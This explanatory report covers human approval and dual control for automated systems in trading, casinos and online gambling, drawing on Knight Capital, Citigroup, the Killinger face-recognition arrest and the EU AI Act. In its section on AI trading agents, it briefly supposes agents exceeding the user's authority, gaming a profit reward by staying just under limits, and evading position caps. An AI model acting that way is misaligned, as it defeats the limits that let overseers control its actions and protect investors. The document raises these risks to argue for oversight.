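A payment can usually wait for a person to approve it, but an automated trading system may send thousands of orders to an exchange in a minute. When a trader wants to sell $58 million of shares, she usually enters a single instruction, called a parent order. Software splits it into many small child orders and sends them out over several hours, because selling everything at once would push the price down. It chooses the size and timing of each child order from prices that change many times a second, so the price would have moved by the time a person had approved one.

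Nobody could keep up with the volume of trades either. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes an extreme case in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), its order against a broker whose malfunctioning software made 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. A person who spent ten seconds reviewing each trade would have needed more than 11,000 hours, or over five years of full-time work.

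Firms therefore apply dual control to decisions people make before trading starts. A trading desk proposes a strategy, and a risk officer outside the desk approves it. The desk cannot raise its limits without the officer's agreement. One technician installs new software, and another checks the installation.

People can still approve large parent orders because traders enter few of them. A bank could sort these orders into approval tiers, as it does for payments, and require a second person to approve any sale above $100 million. This could catch a faulty instruction, but it would not prevent faulty software from mishandling a correct one.

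### From software release to review after trading

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, applies to brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to exchanges, and covers their customers' orders as well as their own. In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2017/589 sets detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. Firms should check it for amendments made since its publication in 2017.

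Supervision starts with the release of new software or a new strategy. The EU regulation requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each new algorithm and each substantial update. The US rule more generally requires controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. It does not mention a second technician, but the SEC found that Knight broke this requirement partly because its controls over software releases were inadequate.

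Before releasing the algorithm, the firm tests it away from the live market, as the EU regulation requires. Useful tests simulate missing prices, sudden price moves and duplicated orders. The US rule has no separate testing requirement, so testing falls under its general duty.

Hard limits apply to each order before it reaches an exchange. A price limit rejects orders far from the current market price, a size limit rejects very large ones, and an exposure limit caps the firm's total risk. Under the US rule, a firm must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the firm itself. It must also block apparent duplicates and orders outside set price or size ranges. The EU regulation also requires limits on order prices, values and volumes.

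Like a cumulative limit on payments, an exposure limit has to count pending orders. Knight's position limits ignored them.

The EU regulation requires both the trader responsible for the algorithm and independent risk staff to monitor it while it trades. The trader knows the strategy best, but may be slow to suspect a fault in it. In the SEC's view, monitoring cannot replace automatic limits. It criticised Knight for relying on a monitoring screen that could not stop orders.

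If the limits and the monitoring fail, someone has to use the kill switch. The EU regulation requires firms to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately in an emergency. The US rule does not specify a kill switch, but the SEC said Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

After trading, staff compare the firm's records with those of exchanges and brokers, and investigate rejected orders and dismissed warnings. The EU regulation requires controls after trading as well as before it. The US rule requires firms to review the effectiveness of their controls at least once a year, and requires the chief executive to certify that the controls comply. The SEC treated it as a violation that Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

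### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because a technician had not copied new code to one of eight servers. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) said this was its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

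The servers ran the program that split parent orders into child orders. They still contained Power Peg, a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code to replace an old feature, Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched it on. A technician installed the new code on only seven servers. Nobody else reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

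On 1 August those seven servers handled customers' orders correctly. On the eighth server, the setting switched on Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it no longer counted completed trades. It turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of other shares, which it did not own.

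The SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the failure. This is plausible because a second technician would have had only eight servers to compare. But if he had read only his colleague's list of completed steps, he might have missed the same server. It would be safer to have software compare the files on all eight servers and base the second approval on the result.

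Knight also had warnings. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent employees 97 emails that named the affected program and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Nobody had acted on them by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and the recipients generally did not read such messages as they arrived. When a message goes to a whole group, each person can also assume that a colleague will deal with it. Knight could have blocked the program from trading until a named employee had explained the error.

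Once the market opened, the unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit. At that morning's average pace, they would have passed that limit in about a second. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen, but the screen did not show the limits, send alerts or keep up when trading was heavy.

The technology team then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and Power Peg started on those too. Returning to the previous version is a common response to a bad release, but here it made the problem worse. If the team had disconnected the system first, it could have looked for the cause without adding to the losses.

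Knight had missed an earlier chance to improve its controls. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a desk kept using test data after a disaster-recovery exercise. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not broadly consider whether other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Citigroup's blocks and warnings

A hard block stops an order whatever the trader does, but the trader can dismiss a warning and continue. Citigroup called its warnings "soft blocks", which makes them sound stronger than they were. On 2 May 2022, one order at its London trading firm triggered both hard blocks and warnings, and the software listed 711 messages in a single pop-up window.

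According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million as the quantity instead of the value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that normally showed the basket's value. Because a price feed was unavailable, the software had multiplied the quantity by −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

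The basket contained 349 separate stock orders, which Citigroup's controls reduced in stages:

| What happened | Stock orders | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled orders | 58 | $248 billion |
| The algorithmic trading system rejected orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The system suspended orders during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
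| Orders remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Two hard blocks stopped any stock order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million each, more than ten times the intended value of the whole basket.

The trader could dismiss all the other messages with one click. These warned about stock orders above $50 million, orders above 30% of a stock's average daily trading volume, and baskets above $100 million. The software showed only 18 messages at a time and did not require the trader to scroll down. The warning about the basket's total was at the bottom of the list, and it gave no amount because market data was missing. The trader overrode the warnings, then clicked "OK" in a final window that showed a total of about $196 billion.

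These warnings did not provide dual control, because the person who made the mistake also decided whether to ignore them. Citigroup could have required a colleague to approve any basket above $100 million after seeing a single, prominently displayed total. If the software could not calculate the total, it should have rejected the order.

A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled the entire basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, with a limit of $4 billion in 2022, but the London desk had none. Citigroup added the same limit in London 11 days after the error and reduced the maximum for each stock order from $2 billion to $250 million. The $4 billion limit is nearly 70 times what the trader meant to sell, so it stops only extreme errors. Smaller ones still need a warning that someone other than the trader has to clear.

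The algorithm limited the damage by spreading the sale over the day. Within five minutes of the first sales, one European index had fallen to just over 4% below its previous close. The trader cancelled the remaining orders about 14 minutes after selling began, by which time Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares. Citigroup lost $48 million.

Two monitoring teams failed to catch the error. The desk that normally watched the algorithm was on leave and had handed over its duties eight minutes before the order. The stand-ins did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders while they were calling other desks and reading the news to find out why the market had fallen. A second team's software filtered out most of the relevant alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader had found the mistake by checking a separate source of evidence, the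 firm's risk positions. An employee later caught Citigroup's $81 trillion entry in a similar way, from account balances.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the Bank of England's supervisor of large financial firms, faults Citigroup for testing its systems one by one without testing how orders moved between them. UK rules require trading systems to have appropriate limits, prevent erroneous orders and undergo full testing and proper monitoring. Two regulators fined the firm about £62 million in total.

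Citigroup's limits had also been changed without dual control. In another system, traders changed a cap on order values 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the approval that the firm's policy required. In the system that traded the basket, a control suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by 5%. Staff raised that threshold to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed the change until after the error. Like a relaxed payment threshold, the change should have had an expiry date.

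In the US, too, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, found firms with unreasonable capital and credit thresholds, according to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*. ACA Group's *FINRA Releases 2026 Oversight Report Highlighting AI, Cybersecurity, and Compliance Risks* advises firms to document any changes to these controls during the day.

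### When stopping is risky

Stopping a trading system can leave a firm with a half-completed transaction, unlike cancelling a pending payment, which leaves the money where it was. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes a May 2018 case in which a client wanted to move its shares from a competitor to Citigroup. Citigroup had to buy and sell about 3.5 million shares of one company at the same closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because they exceeded its €20 million limit.

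The exchange's limit stopped both sides of the transaction, a purchase and a sale. A monitoring desk saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and resubmitted it. The first part, for 2 million shares, went through, but the desk did not notice the rejected sale until the closing auction had ended. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, costing Citigroup $2.7 million.

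A kill switch can cause a similar imbalance. Suppose a firm owns $200 million of shares and has sold index futures of the same value, so that a general market fall costs it little. Its futures system malfunctions and starts buying the futures back. If an operator disconnects everything after the system has bought back half of them, $100 million of shares remain unprotected, and a 2% market fall would cost the firm $2 million.

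Waiting to prepare an orderly exit may be worse than stopping a faulty system immediately. If the fault costs $500,000 a minute and staff need ten minutes to prepare, waiting costs $5 million. At $20,000 a minute, it costs $200,000. Staff rarely know the rate while a fault is developing. Knight Capital's losses averaged about $10 million for each minute its system kept trading.

A staged shutdown lets the firm contain a fault without abandoning its positions. The software first rejects new orders that would increase the firm's exposure, then cancels unfilled orders. Staff use a separate system to sell or hedge the remaining positions in pieces small enough not to move the price much. They can disconnect the faulty system once it has no orders left to cancel. Disconnecting it earlier may leave orders at an exchange that could still be filled.

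This sequence depends on accurate position data. Knight's monitoring reports were late and inaccurate, so an order that seemed to reduce a position might have increased it. When the data is unreliable or losses are growing very quickly, the operator should block all new orders from the faulty system, cancel the outstanding ones and manage the positions by hand.

The firm should decide beforehand what triggers each stage. For example, the software could reject orders that add exposure once losses reach 80% of the daily limit. As with held payments, one person should be able to stop the system, but restarting it should require both a trader and a risk officer. The restart should also cover both sides of any linked transaction.

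Rehearsals can show how long a shutdown takes. The Citigroup trader noticed a problem at 9:07 but needed several attempts to cancel the basket and did not succeed until 9:10:30. At the average pace of the sale, the firm would have sold about $350 million of shares in that time.

### How far AI agents trade alone

The software that failed at Knight and the algorithm that sold Citigroup's shares both followed fixed rules. An AI agent might choose what to trade as well as how to trade it. That makes it harder to approve its strategy beforehand, because the agent may develop a new one.

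FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) includes a new section on generative AI, which warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the user's authority or reason in ways that are hard to trace. A badly designed reward could also lead an agent to make decisions that harm investors or markets. For example, an agent rewarded only for daily profit might keep its positions just below every limit.

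The report suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict agents' actions. It does not say which trades an agent may make alone or set an amount above which a person must approve a trade. Existing rules still apply, including FINRA's requirement that each firm have a supervisory system suited to its business. SEC examiners also plan to assess whether firms' use of AI fits their supervisory duties, according to the National Law Review's *The SEC's 2027 Examination Priorities*.

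There is little evidence about how much freedom firms give trading agents. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a post by FINRA executive Ruppert, lists trade execution agents among the types of agent that firms are beginning to explore. These agents analyse markets, generate strategies and carry out transactions with "varying levels of human oversight". Ruppert does not say how many firms use them or how much money they control.

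In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitors and tightly constrained execution tools. Gong bases this forecast on a conceptual argument and did not survey what firms allow.

Bounded autonomy is also a sensible design. An agent could propose selling $58 million of shares by the close, a person could approve that parent order, and conventional software could send the child orders within hard limits. The approver would have time to check each proposal if the agent made only a few a day.

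An agent that changes its positions every few seconds needs a fixed limit on their size instead of approval for each trade. If the firm can tolerate a $100,000 loss and assumes that prices could move 10% against the agent before anyone closed its positions, it should cap those positions at $1 million, counting purchases and short sales together. The agent must not be able to change the cap or get around it by borrowing.

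New prompts and tools can change an agent's behaviour, so the firm should treat each one as a software release, with new tests and a second approval. FINRA suggests that firms record which model version they used and when. These records would help investigators connect a change in trading to a change in the model.

Even well-supervised agents can disrupt markets when they act together. Gong argues that the effect on markets depends less on the models' intelligence alone than on how firms distribute, connect and govern their agents. If 20 banks use similar models and each agent sells $50 million of the same shares after the same news, each order may be within its bank's limits even though the agents are selling $1 billion in total. A bank can lower its limits when prices fall quickly, but it cannot see the other banks' pending orders.

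## Two-person controls and AI surveillance in casinos

People still move much of the money on a casino floor by hand, slowly enough for a colleague to check each transfer. Chips are almost as good as cash, and a dealer may handle tens of thousands of dollars' worth in a shift. Casinos therefore put a second person and a camera at the points where chips or cash change hands.

The US federal standards for casinos run by Native American tribes and Nevada's state rules both set out these controls in detail. Under federal law, Class II gaming includes bingo, card games such as poker in which customers play against each other, and machines that look like slot machines but run on a bingo draw. eCFR's *Minimum Internal Control Standards for Class II Gaming* (2012), also known as Part 543, sets binding rules for these games.

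Blackjack, roulette and ordinary slot machines are Class III games, which Part 542 used to cover. In 2006, a federal appeals court held that the National Indian Gaming Commission had no authority to enforce its standards for these games. The commission suspended the standards in 2018 and issued non-binding advice instead, *Guidance on the Class III Minimum Internal Control Standards* (2018). Agreements between tribes and states still adopt the federal standards by reference, so the standards that bind a casino depend on its own agreement.

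### Moving chips to a table

Suppose a blackjack table needs another $20,000 in chips from the cage, the secure area where cashiers keep cash and chips. Casinos call this transfer a fill. Under the suspended Part 542, a supervisor authorises the request and passes it to the cage. A cashier prepares a fill slip and counts out the chips. A runner carries them to the table, and the dealer counts them again. All four sign the slip.

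In the last step, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Internal Control Procedures Table Games* (2024), the dealer verifies the chips in public view, puts them in the table's tray, and then puts the slip in the drop box, a locked container attached to the table. The dealer also counts chips in public view when they go back to the cage.

The public count matters because the accounts may not reveal a theft. A casino calculates what a table won like this:

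win = contents of the drop box + closing chips + chips returned − opening chips − fills

If the runner and the dealer sign for $20,000 but only $19,000 reaches the tray, the table's win falls by $1,000. Nobody looking only at the total could tell that shortfall from a customer's lucky hand. A camera over the table could show that the chips were missing.

Part 543 requires fewer signatures in poker rooms. A supervisor authorises each exchange, and the dealer and runner verify it. The supervisor need not approve exchanges if each table keeps a fixed sum and runners make the exchanges. At the end of each shift, two employees, one of them a supervisor, independently count the chips and sign for them.

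Nevada has similar rules for gambling on credit. A customer who borrows chips signs a marker, a promise to repay. Cancelling a marker wipes out the debt, so the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Minimum Internal Control Standards Table Games* (2023) requires two employees to sign, at least one of them a supervisor. If they sign electronically, each must log in separately.

Nevada also tightens approval when the computer system fails. Management sets the amount above which a supervisor must approve chips issued for a voucher. That amount can normally be no higher than $10,000, but the limit drops to $1,000 during a system failure. A bank could likewise lower its approval thresholds for AI-prepared payments whenever a fraud model or price feed is unavailable. Sendall (2026), in *Minimum Internal Control Standards*, announced proposed revisions to Nevada's rules in August, so casinos there should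 check which version applies.

### Paying a large jackpot

Suppose a customer wins $30,000 on a bingo-based machine at a tribal casino that earns $40 million a year from gambling. If staff pay the prize by hand, two people must confirm that the claim is valid and that the card shows the winning pattern. For any prize above $1,200, two people must also authorise, sign and witness the payment. Above a second threshold, one of the two must be a supervisor or manager from outside the bingo operation:

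| Casino's annual gambling revenue | Prize that needs an independent supervisor |
|---|---|
| $3 million to $8 million | Above $5,000 |
| $8 million to $15 million | Above $10,000 |
| $15 million to $100 million | Above $20,000 |
| Over $100 million | Above $50,000 |

The $30,000 prize therefore needs one. A casino may set lower thresholds if its tribal regulator approves them.

The gaming system can replace one of the two people, but not the supervisor. It is somewhat unclear how far this applies, because another clause requires at least two employees to sign the record of a manual payout. A casino that wants to count the system as a signatory should ask its tribal regulator first. The system can be the only check when it pays a prize automatically.

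It makes sense to give this job to a machine because the system holds the record of the draw and applies a fixed rule to it, and an employee from outside the bingo operation has to confirm that the installed software matches the version a laboratory tested. By contrast, an AI model that judges whether a win looks suspicious could add a reason to investigate, but it shouldn't replace a signature because nobody can certify its answer in advance.

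### Collecting and counting the cash

Casinos call the collection of cash from tables and machines the drop. For card tables at a casino with revenue above $15 million, the eCFR text requires the following staff:

| Step | Minimum staff | Who they are |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the keys | 3 | Members of the drop team |
| Remove and carry the boxes | 2 | At least one from outside the card games department |
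| Count the money | 3 | People independent of the department whose money they count |
| Verify the final total | 2 | A supervisor and another member of the count team |
| Receive the money | 1 | A cage employee, or someone else independent of the game and the count |

Smaller casinos need two people instead of three for the keys and the count. The drop team must tell surveillance before it starts, and the keys stay with a department that neither collects nor counts the money. It takes three people from separate departments, including management, to get an emergency key for the machine boxes.

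In the count room, the team empties one box at a time and shows each empty box to another team member, an observer or surveillance. Everyone signs the count sheet, and two people verify any correction. The paperwork then goes separately to accounting, while the cage employee counts the money without knowing the team's total, an independent check that payment approval screens usually lack.

The blind count catches money that disappears between the count room and the cage, but not money that disappears earlier. If the counters take $5,000 from a machine box holding $100,000 and write down $95,000, the cage will also count $95,000. Accounting can find the theft by comparing the $95,000 with the machine's meter, which recorded $100,000. The counters aren't allowed to see the meter reading until the cage has accepted the money, so they can't adjust their figures to match it.

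A card table has no such meter, so protecting its cash depends more on cameras and on the counters watching each other. Having counters watch each other is a weak protection if they agree to steal together. To reduce that risk, the rules say that a team of the minimum size can't consist of the same people more than four days a week, and that its members must regularly swap tasks. Schikora's bribery experiment supports changing partners regularly for a similar reason.

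### Why surveillance is separate

In a casino's gaming operation, a dealer works under a floor supervisor, who watches several tables and settles disputes, and a shift manager runs the floor. Surveillance, internal audit and the regulator should be separate from that operation.

Surveillance staff have to be able to report misconduct by the shift manager. If the shift manager controlled their budget or supervised them, he could ask them to point a camera elsewhere during a suspicious fill, or discourage them from investigating a profitable customer. Casinos therefore commonly have surveillance answer to someone outside the gaming department, such as an audit committee or the tribal regulator. Part 543 defines independence as separating the people who monitor an activity from those who perform it, but its section on surveillance does not specify which executive is in charge, so each casino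 has to settle that in its own rules.

Part 543 requires casinos with revenue above $8 million to have a staffed surveillance room with restricted entry and an access log. Each card table and cashier's station needs a dedicated camera. If one of these cameras fails, the casino must immediately arrange an alternative, such as extra supervisors.

Because surveillance is separate, its staff may not know that a manager has agreed to an unusual bet with a regular customer, so they will raise some needless questions. Surveillance staff can also be bribed, which is why auditors need access to their logs.

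The minimum period for keeping recordings seems too short. Casinos must keep ordinary footage for seven days and footage of suspected crimes for a year. But some accounting reviews take place only once a month. By the time an auditor notices an odd pattern, the casino may have deleted the footage that would explain it. Keeping footage for at least 45 days would cover the month and leave time for the review.

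Internal auditors must examine every department at least once a year and report directly to the tribe, its regulator or an audit committee. They check within six months that managers have corrected any failures. An outside accountant assesses compliance each year. Nevada's regulator must approve gaming devices before a casino installs them, as Eberwein (2026) reminded licensees in *Updated Submission Standards and Forms*.

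### Table cameras, tagged chips and alerts

AI can monitor every hand, which is more than surveillance staff can watch. Some casinos use chips that contain radio tags. A reader under the table identifies the chips in each betting area, and a camera or an electronic card dispenser records the cards. Software works out the correct payout and compares it with the chips the dealer hands over. If a customer bets $500 and gets a blackjack that pays three to two, the dealer should pay $750. If the dealer pays $1,000 instead, the software reports a $250 overpayment.

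The difference doesn't show whether the dealer made a mistake or was helping a friend, so surveillance staff have to review the recording and the dealer's earlier errors. The software can also misread a hand covering a stack of chips, so a supervisor should not take money back from a customer because of an alert alone.

Even a small rate of false alerts creates a lot of work. Suppose a casino deals 48,000 hands a day and pays one in 2,000 incorrectly. If the software catches 90% of these errors and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other hands, it will produce about 22 correct alerts and 240 false ones. Only about one alert in 12 will be genuine. Surveillance staff could review payout differences above $100 immediately and look for patterns in the smaller ones at the end of the day.

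Tagged chips are an established product, and large casinos in Macau use them at baccarat tables. Vendors also advertise software that recognises cheating or collusion from behaviour, but its accuracy is much harder to verify because there is no correct payout to check it against and the casino rarely learns which unflagged customers were cheating. A vendor's accuracy figure is of little use without the number of false alerts on a busy floor. Until a casino has measured that number itself, an alert from this software should only prompt someone to watch the recording.

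### A face-recognition alert and the Killinger case

On 17 September 2023, the Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, called the police about a man it mistook for "M.E.", whom it had barred months earlier for sleeping there. According to Keyser-Cooper's *Complaint* (2026), the casino told the police that its AI face-recognition software had positively identified him. The man was Jason Killinger, Keyser-Cooper's client.

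The software had labelled Killinger a "100 percent match", according to the news site Futurism. Casino security detained him, and a police officer arrested him and accused him of using a fake ID. According to Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino Arrest*, Killinger says he tried to show the officer several identity documents, a pay stub and his vehicle registration. He also says he was accused of getting a false driving licence from a friend at the motor vehicle department.

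Much of this account is still Killinger's side of a lawsuit. He settled with the casino for an undisclosed sum, and in March 2026 a judge let him add the city as a defendant over allegedly poor training. She found that qualified immunity, which protects officials from some lawsuits, covered the arrest itself. Claims against the officer for excessive force, malicious prosecution and fabricating evidence were still pending.

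The officer testified that police custom and policy were to accept face-recognition matches from reputable businesses as identification, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. He has since had training and admitted that he would not make the same decision again. If Killinger's account is right, the officer relied on the casino, which had relied on the software, so the second check added almost nothing.

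A match score measures the similarity between two images. It is not the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on how many barred people come in. Suppose 10,000 people visit a casino in a day, two of them barred. If the software identifies 90% of barred visitors and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other visitors, it will produce an average of 1.8 correct alerts and about 10 false ones that day. About 15% of the alerts will be correct, regardless of the scores displayed.

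Before detaining anyone, the casino should have two people confirm different things. The first must confirm that the visitor is the barred person in the file photograph. A trained surveillance employee can do this by comparing the visitor with that photograph and four photographs of similar-looking people, without seeing the software's score or choice. The employee must be allowed to answer "none of them", and should also compare height, scars and tattoos if the file records them.

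The second person, a security supervisor, must establish who the visitor is using evidence that did not come from the software, such as an identity document or a loyalty account that the visitor opened in person. The supervisor compares the name and date of birth with the record of the ban and confirms that the ban is still in force. Both people should write down their conclusions before they discuss them.

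If either check fails, the casino should let the visitor go on playing and correct the alert. Evidence that contradicts the match must count against it. For example, suppose one barred visitor in 20 carries a convincing ID in a different name, and every wrongly matched visitor carries a genuine ID. If a visitor shows a convincing ID in a name other than the barred person's, the chance that the alert is correct falls from 15% to below 1% (0.09 correct alerts for every 10 false ones). Anyone who suspects a forgery needs separate evidence of it, such as the issuing agency's record.

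Even when two checks succeed, whether the casino may detain someone depends on local law and on what the person has done. A man barred for sleeping does little harm during a ten-minute check, and asking him to leave will usually be enough. If the casino calls the police, it should give them the result of each check, including any contradictory documents, and describe the software's result as a possible match.

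### The EU's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires a second check of this kind. An organisation using a remote biometric identification system may not take any action or decision based on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule will apply to casinos once the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems take effect.

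Remote identification means picking out a person, without his active involvement, by comparing him with a database. Ceiling cameras that search for barred customers are an example. A gate that compares a visitor's face with the passport he has just presented only confirms that he is who he claims to be, so it is not remote identification and the two-person rule does not apply to it.

There is also an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, but it applies only where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. A casino's private security team could not rely on this exception.

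"Any action" is broad enough that a guard who asks a visitor for ID because of an unverified alert may already be acting on the match. An EU casino would be safer if both people checked the match against images and records before anyone approached the visitor. Many European casinos register identity documents at the entrance, so the second person could look up who came in.

The rule's main weakness is that it requires two people but not two kinds of evidence. The Act's preamble allows one of them to be the system's operator, lets them come from different organisations, and suggests that a record of their separate confirmations in the system's log could be enough. Two operators could each glance at the same pair of similar faces and click "confirm". A guard and a police officer could also both confirm an identification by relying on a "100 percent match", although the Act would require both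 to have suitable training. The casino therefore has to make sure that the two checks are independent.

### Changing an online game

At an online casino, one employee who can change a bonus, a payout rate or a jackpot can cost the business more than a dishonest dealer could. The closest rule in the eCFR text covers the software that awards bonuses and credits in tribal casinos. Supervisors from outside the department that wants a change must authorise it, or the department's own supervisors may make the change if they document it and independent supervisors check a random sample every month.

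Monthly checks would be too slow for online casinos. If an employee enters a $10 bonus as $100 and 2,000 customers claim it each day, the casino loses an extra $180,000 a day, or $5.4 million in 30 days. A second person should approve the exact change before it takes effect, and a hard limit should cap the promotion's total payout.

Changes to payout rates need an approver who does not benefit from the game's revenue, because a lower rate makes the casino money at its customers' expense. A product manager could request the change and a technician could prepare it. A compliance employee would then compare the new settings with the version that the regulator or its test laboratory approved, and only that employee could release them. Part 543 similarly bars IT staff with access to gaming systems from signing payout forms or handling cash.

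Monitoring a game's results is a poor substitute for checking its payout settings, because a wrong setting can take months to detect. If the standard deviation of a single spin is ten times the stake, the average payout over n spins has a standard error of 10 ÷ √n stakes. The casino would need a million spins for a two-percentage-point drop in the payout rate to equal two standard errors, since (2 × 10 ÷ 0.02)² = 1,000,000. A popular online game could reach that in a day. A game with 5,000 spins a day would take more than six months, and every customer during that time would get worse odds than the casino advertised.

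Before a casino pays a large online jackpot, one employee should confirm the win from the game server's record, and another should verify the winner's identity and account. A customer's screenshot is not enough for either check. These two employees should not be able to change the jackpot's size or the share of each bet that feeds it, because they could then create a prize and approve its payment. If an AI agent drafts promotions or adjusts jackpots, two people should also approve its changes before they take effect. Whether to give a bonus to a customer who may be gambling harmfully is a separate decision.

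## Human review of automated decisions about online gamblers

Online gambling operators often let software act before any employee reviews the case, whereas in a bank the review usually comes first. Holding a payment for approval does little harm, but a customer who is chasing his losses (gambling more to win them back) can lose more with every minute of delay. If he loses £200 an hour from 1 a.m. and the first reviewer arrives at 9 a.m., waiting for human approval before blocking him costs him £1,600.

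As with a suspicious payment, software can stop the money from moving, and a person decides whether it may move again.

Suppose a customer called Daniel opened an account with a British operator in March. He normally deposits £40 at weekends. Just after midnight one Tuesday he starts playing online slots, and by 1:40 a.m. he has made five deposits totalling £900. His bank has refused a sixth, and he has asked customer service for a bonus to make up for his losses.

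### From behaviour to a risk score

Great Britain's main rule on such cases is Social Responsibility Code 3.4.3, published in full on the Gambling Commission's *Remote customer interaction* page. It is a licence condition for most online operators, who can be fined or lose their licence for breaching it. Operators must monitor each account from the day it opens, using at least seven kinds of indicator: spending, patterns of spending, time spent gambling, gambling behaviour, contact started by the customer, use of tools such as deposit limits, and account indicators such as failed deposits.

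Daniel's night shows several of these indicators. Each could have an innocent explanation. He may have had a pay rise, and his bank may have refused the deposit because of a technical fault. Together they are more worrying, so the operator's software combines them into a risk score. A simple system adds points for each indicator, while a machine-learning model learns from past customers which combinations tended to come before trouble.

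Operators have often relied too heavily on deposit or loss thresholds. According to the Gambling Commission's *Customer interaction guidance* (2022), many used these as their main or only prompt for contacting a customer, and set them far above what most people can spend on leisure. The Commission wants operators to base thresholds on realistic incomes.

The Dutch regulator, the Kansspelautoriteit, goes further and names amounts. Its policy rule on responsible gambling, *Beleidsregel verantwoord spelen 2024* (2024), lists signals that the regulator may consider when it checks an operator. They include playing for more than six hours in a day, playing at unusual times, especially between midnight and 6 a.m., and having high total net deposits (deposits minus withdrawals) in a calendar month. Where possible, the threshold for net deposits is based on the customer's income, for example 30% of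 monthly net income. Otherwise, it is €700, or €300 for customers aged 18 to 23, and Daniel would have passed either amount in one night.

The operator must be able to recognise a signal within an hour of the events that triggered it. It may depart from the listed signals and the one-hour limit if it can justify doing so. This exception is useful because a fixed figure, though easy to enforce, also flags a wealthy customer who can afford €800 a month.

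### The automatic block and the first review

At 1:41 a.m. the software blocks further deposits, refuses the bonus and sends Daniel a message. Code 3.4.3 requires automated action when a customer shows strong indicators of harm, which each operator defines for itself. It also requires the operator to stop marketing to that customer and prevent him from taking up new bonuses.

The Commission's guidance describes five strengths of action. The right-hand column below suggests who should decide on each.

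| Strength | Examples from the guidance | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Early | A pop-up about spending, or a temporary limit during checks | Software |
| Medium | A phone call, or less direct marketing | An employee makes the call; software can reduce the marketing |
| Medium-strong | Making the customer set a spending limit, or hiding some products | Software, with later review |
| Strong | A limit or time out that the operator imposes, or no bonuses | Software first, then an employee |
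| Very strong | Ending the relationship | An employee |

If the first signs are serious, as they are here, the Code requires the operator to start with strong action where that is appropriate, rather than escalate gradually. The Commission also expects the same protection at night and at weekends as during the day, which few operators could provide without automation.

It is less clear how much human review must follow. The Code states that an operator using automated processes "must manually review their operation in each individual customer's case". But the section on automated action in the Gambling Commission's updated *Customer interaction guidance* (2023) requires a "substantive (manual) review" only if the customer contests a decision. It also describes an immediate block that stays in place until a member of staff has considered what final action to take.

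A workable reading is that an employee briefly reviews every automatic block and examines the case in depth if the customer objects. An operator that skipped the brief review would be relying on guidance that conflicts with the plain words of a licence condition. It would also miss wrongly blocked customers who move to a competitor instead of objecting, and customers who need stronger action than a block.

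The Dutch policy rule is clearer about timing. When net deposits pass the monthly threshold, the operator should immediately block further deposits for the rest of the month, or until it is plausible that the customer can afford them. It should block all play within an hour of when it should have a reasonable suspicion of excessive gambling or addiction, and keep the block until it has established that the suspicion is unfounded. A slow review therefore does not expose the customer to more losses.

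When an automated system blocks a gambler's account, the reviewer should see the gambler's deposits, playing times and earlier contact with staff before seeing the system's score, to limit automation bias. The reviewer can lift the block, replace it with a lower deposit limit or keep it until somebody has spoken to the gambler, and should write down the reasons for the decision.

### How many flags are right

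As with face recognition in a casino, most of a harm model's flags can be wrong. Suppose an operator has 100,000 accounts, of which 2,000 belong to people at serious risk. Its model detects 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

| | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

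Only about a quarter of the 6,500 flags are right. Whether that is good enough depends on what the operator does next. Let p be the share of flags that are right, H the harm that an action prevents when the flag is right, and C the cost to a customer when it is wrong. The action does more good than harm when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

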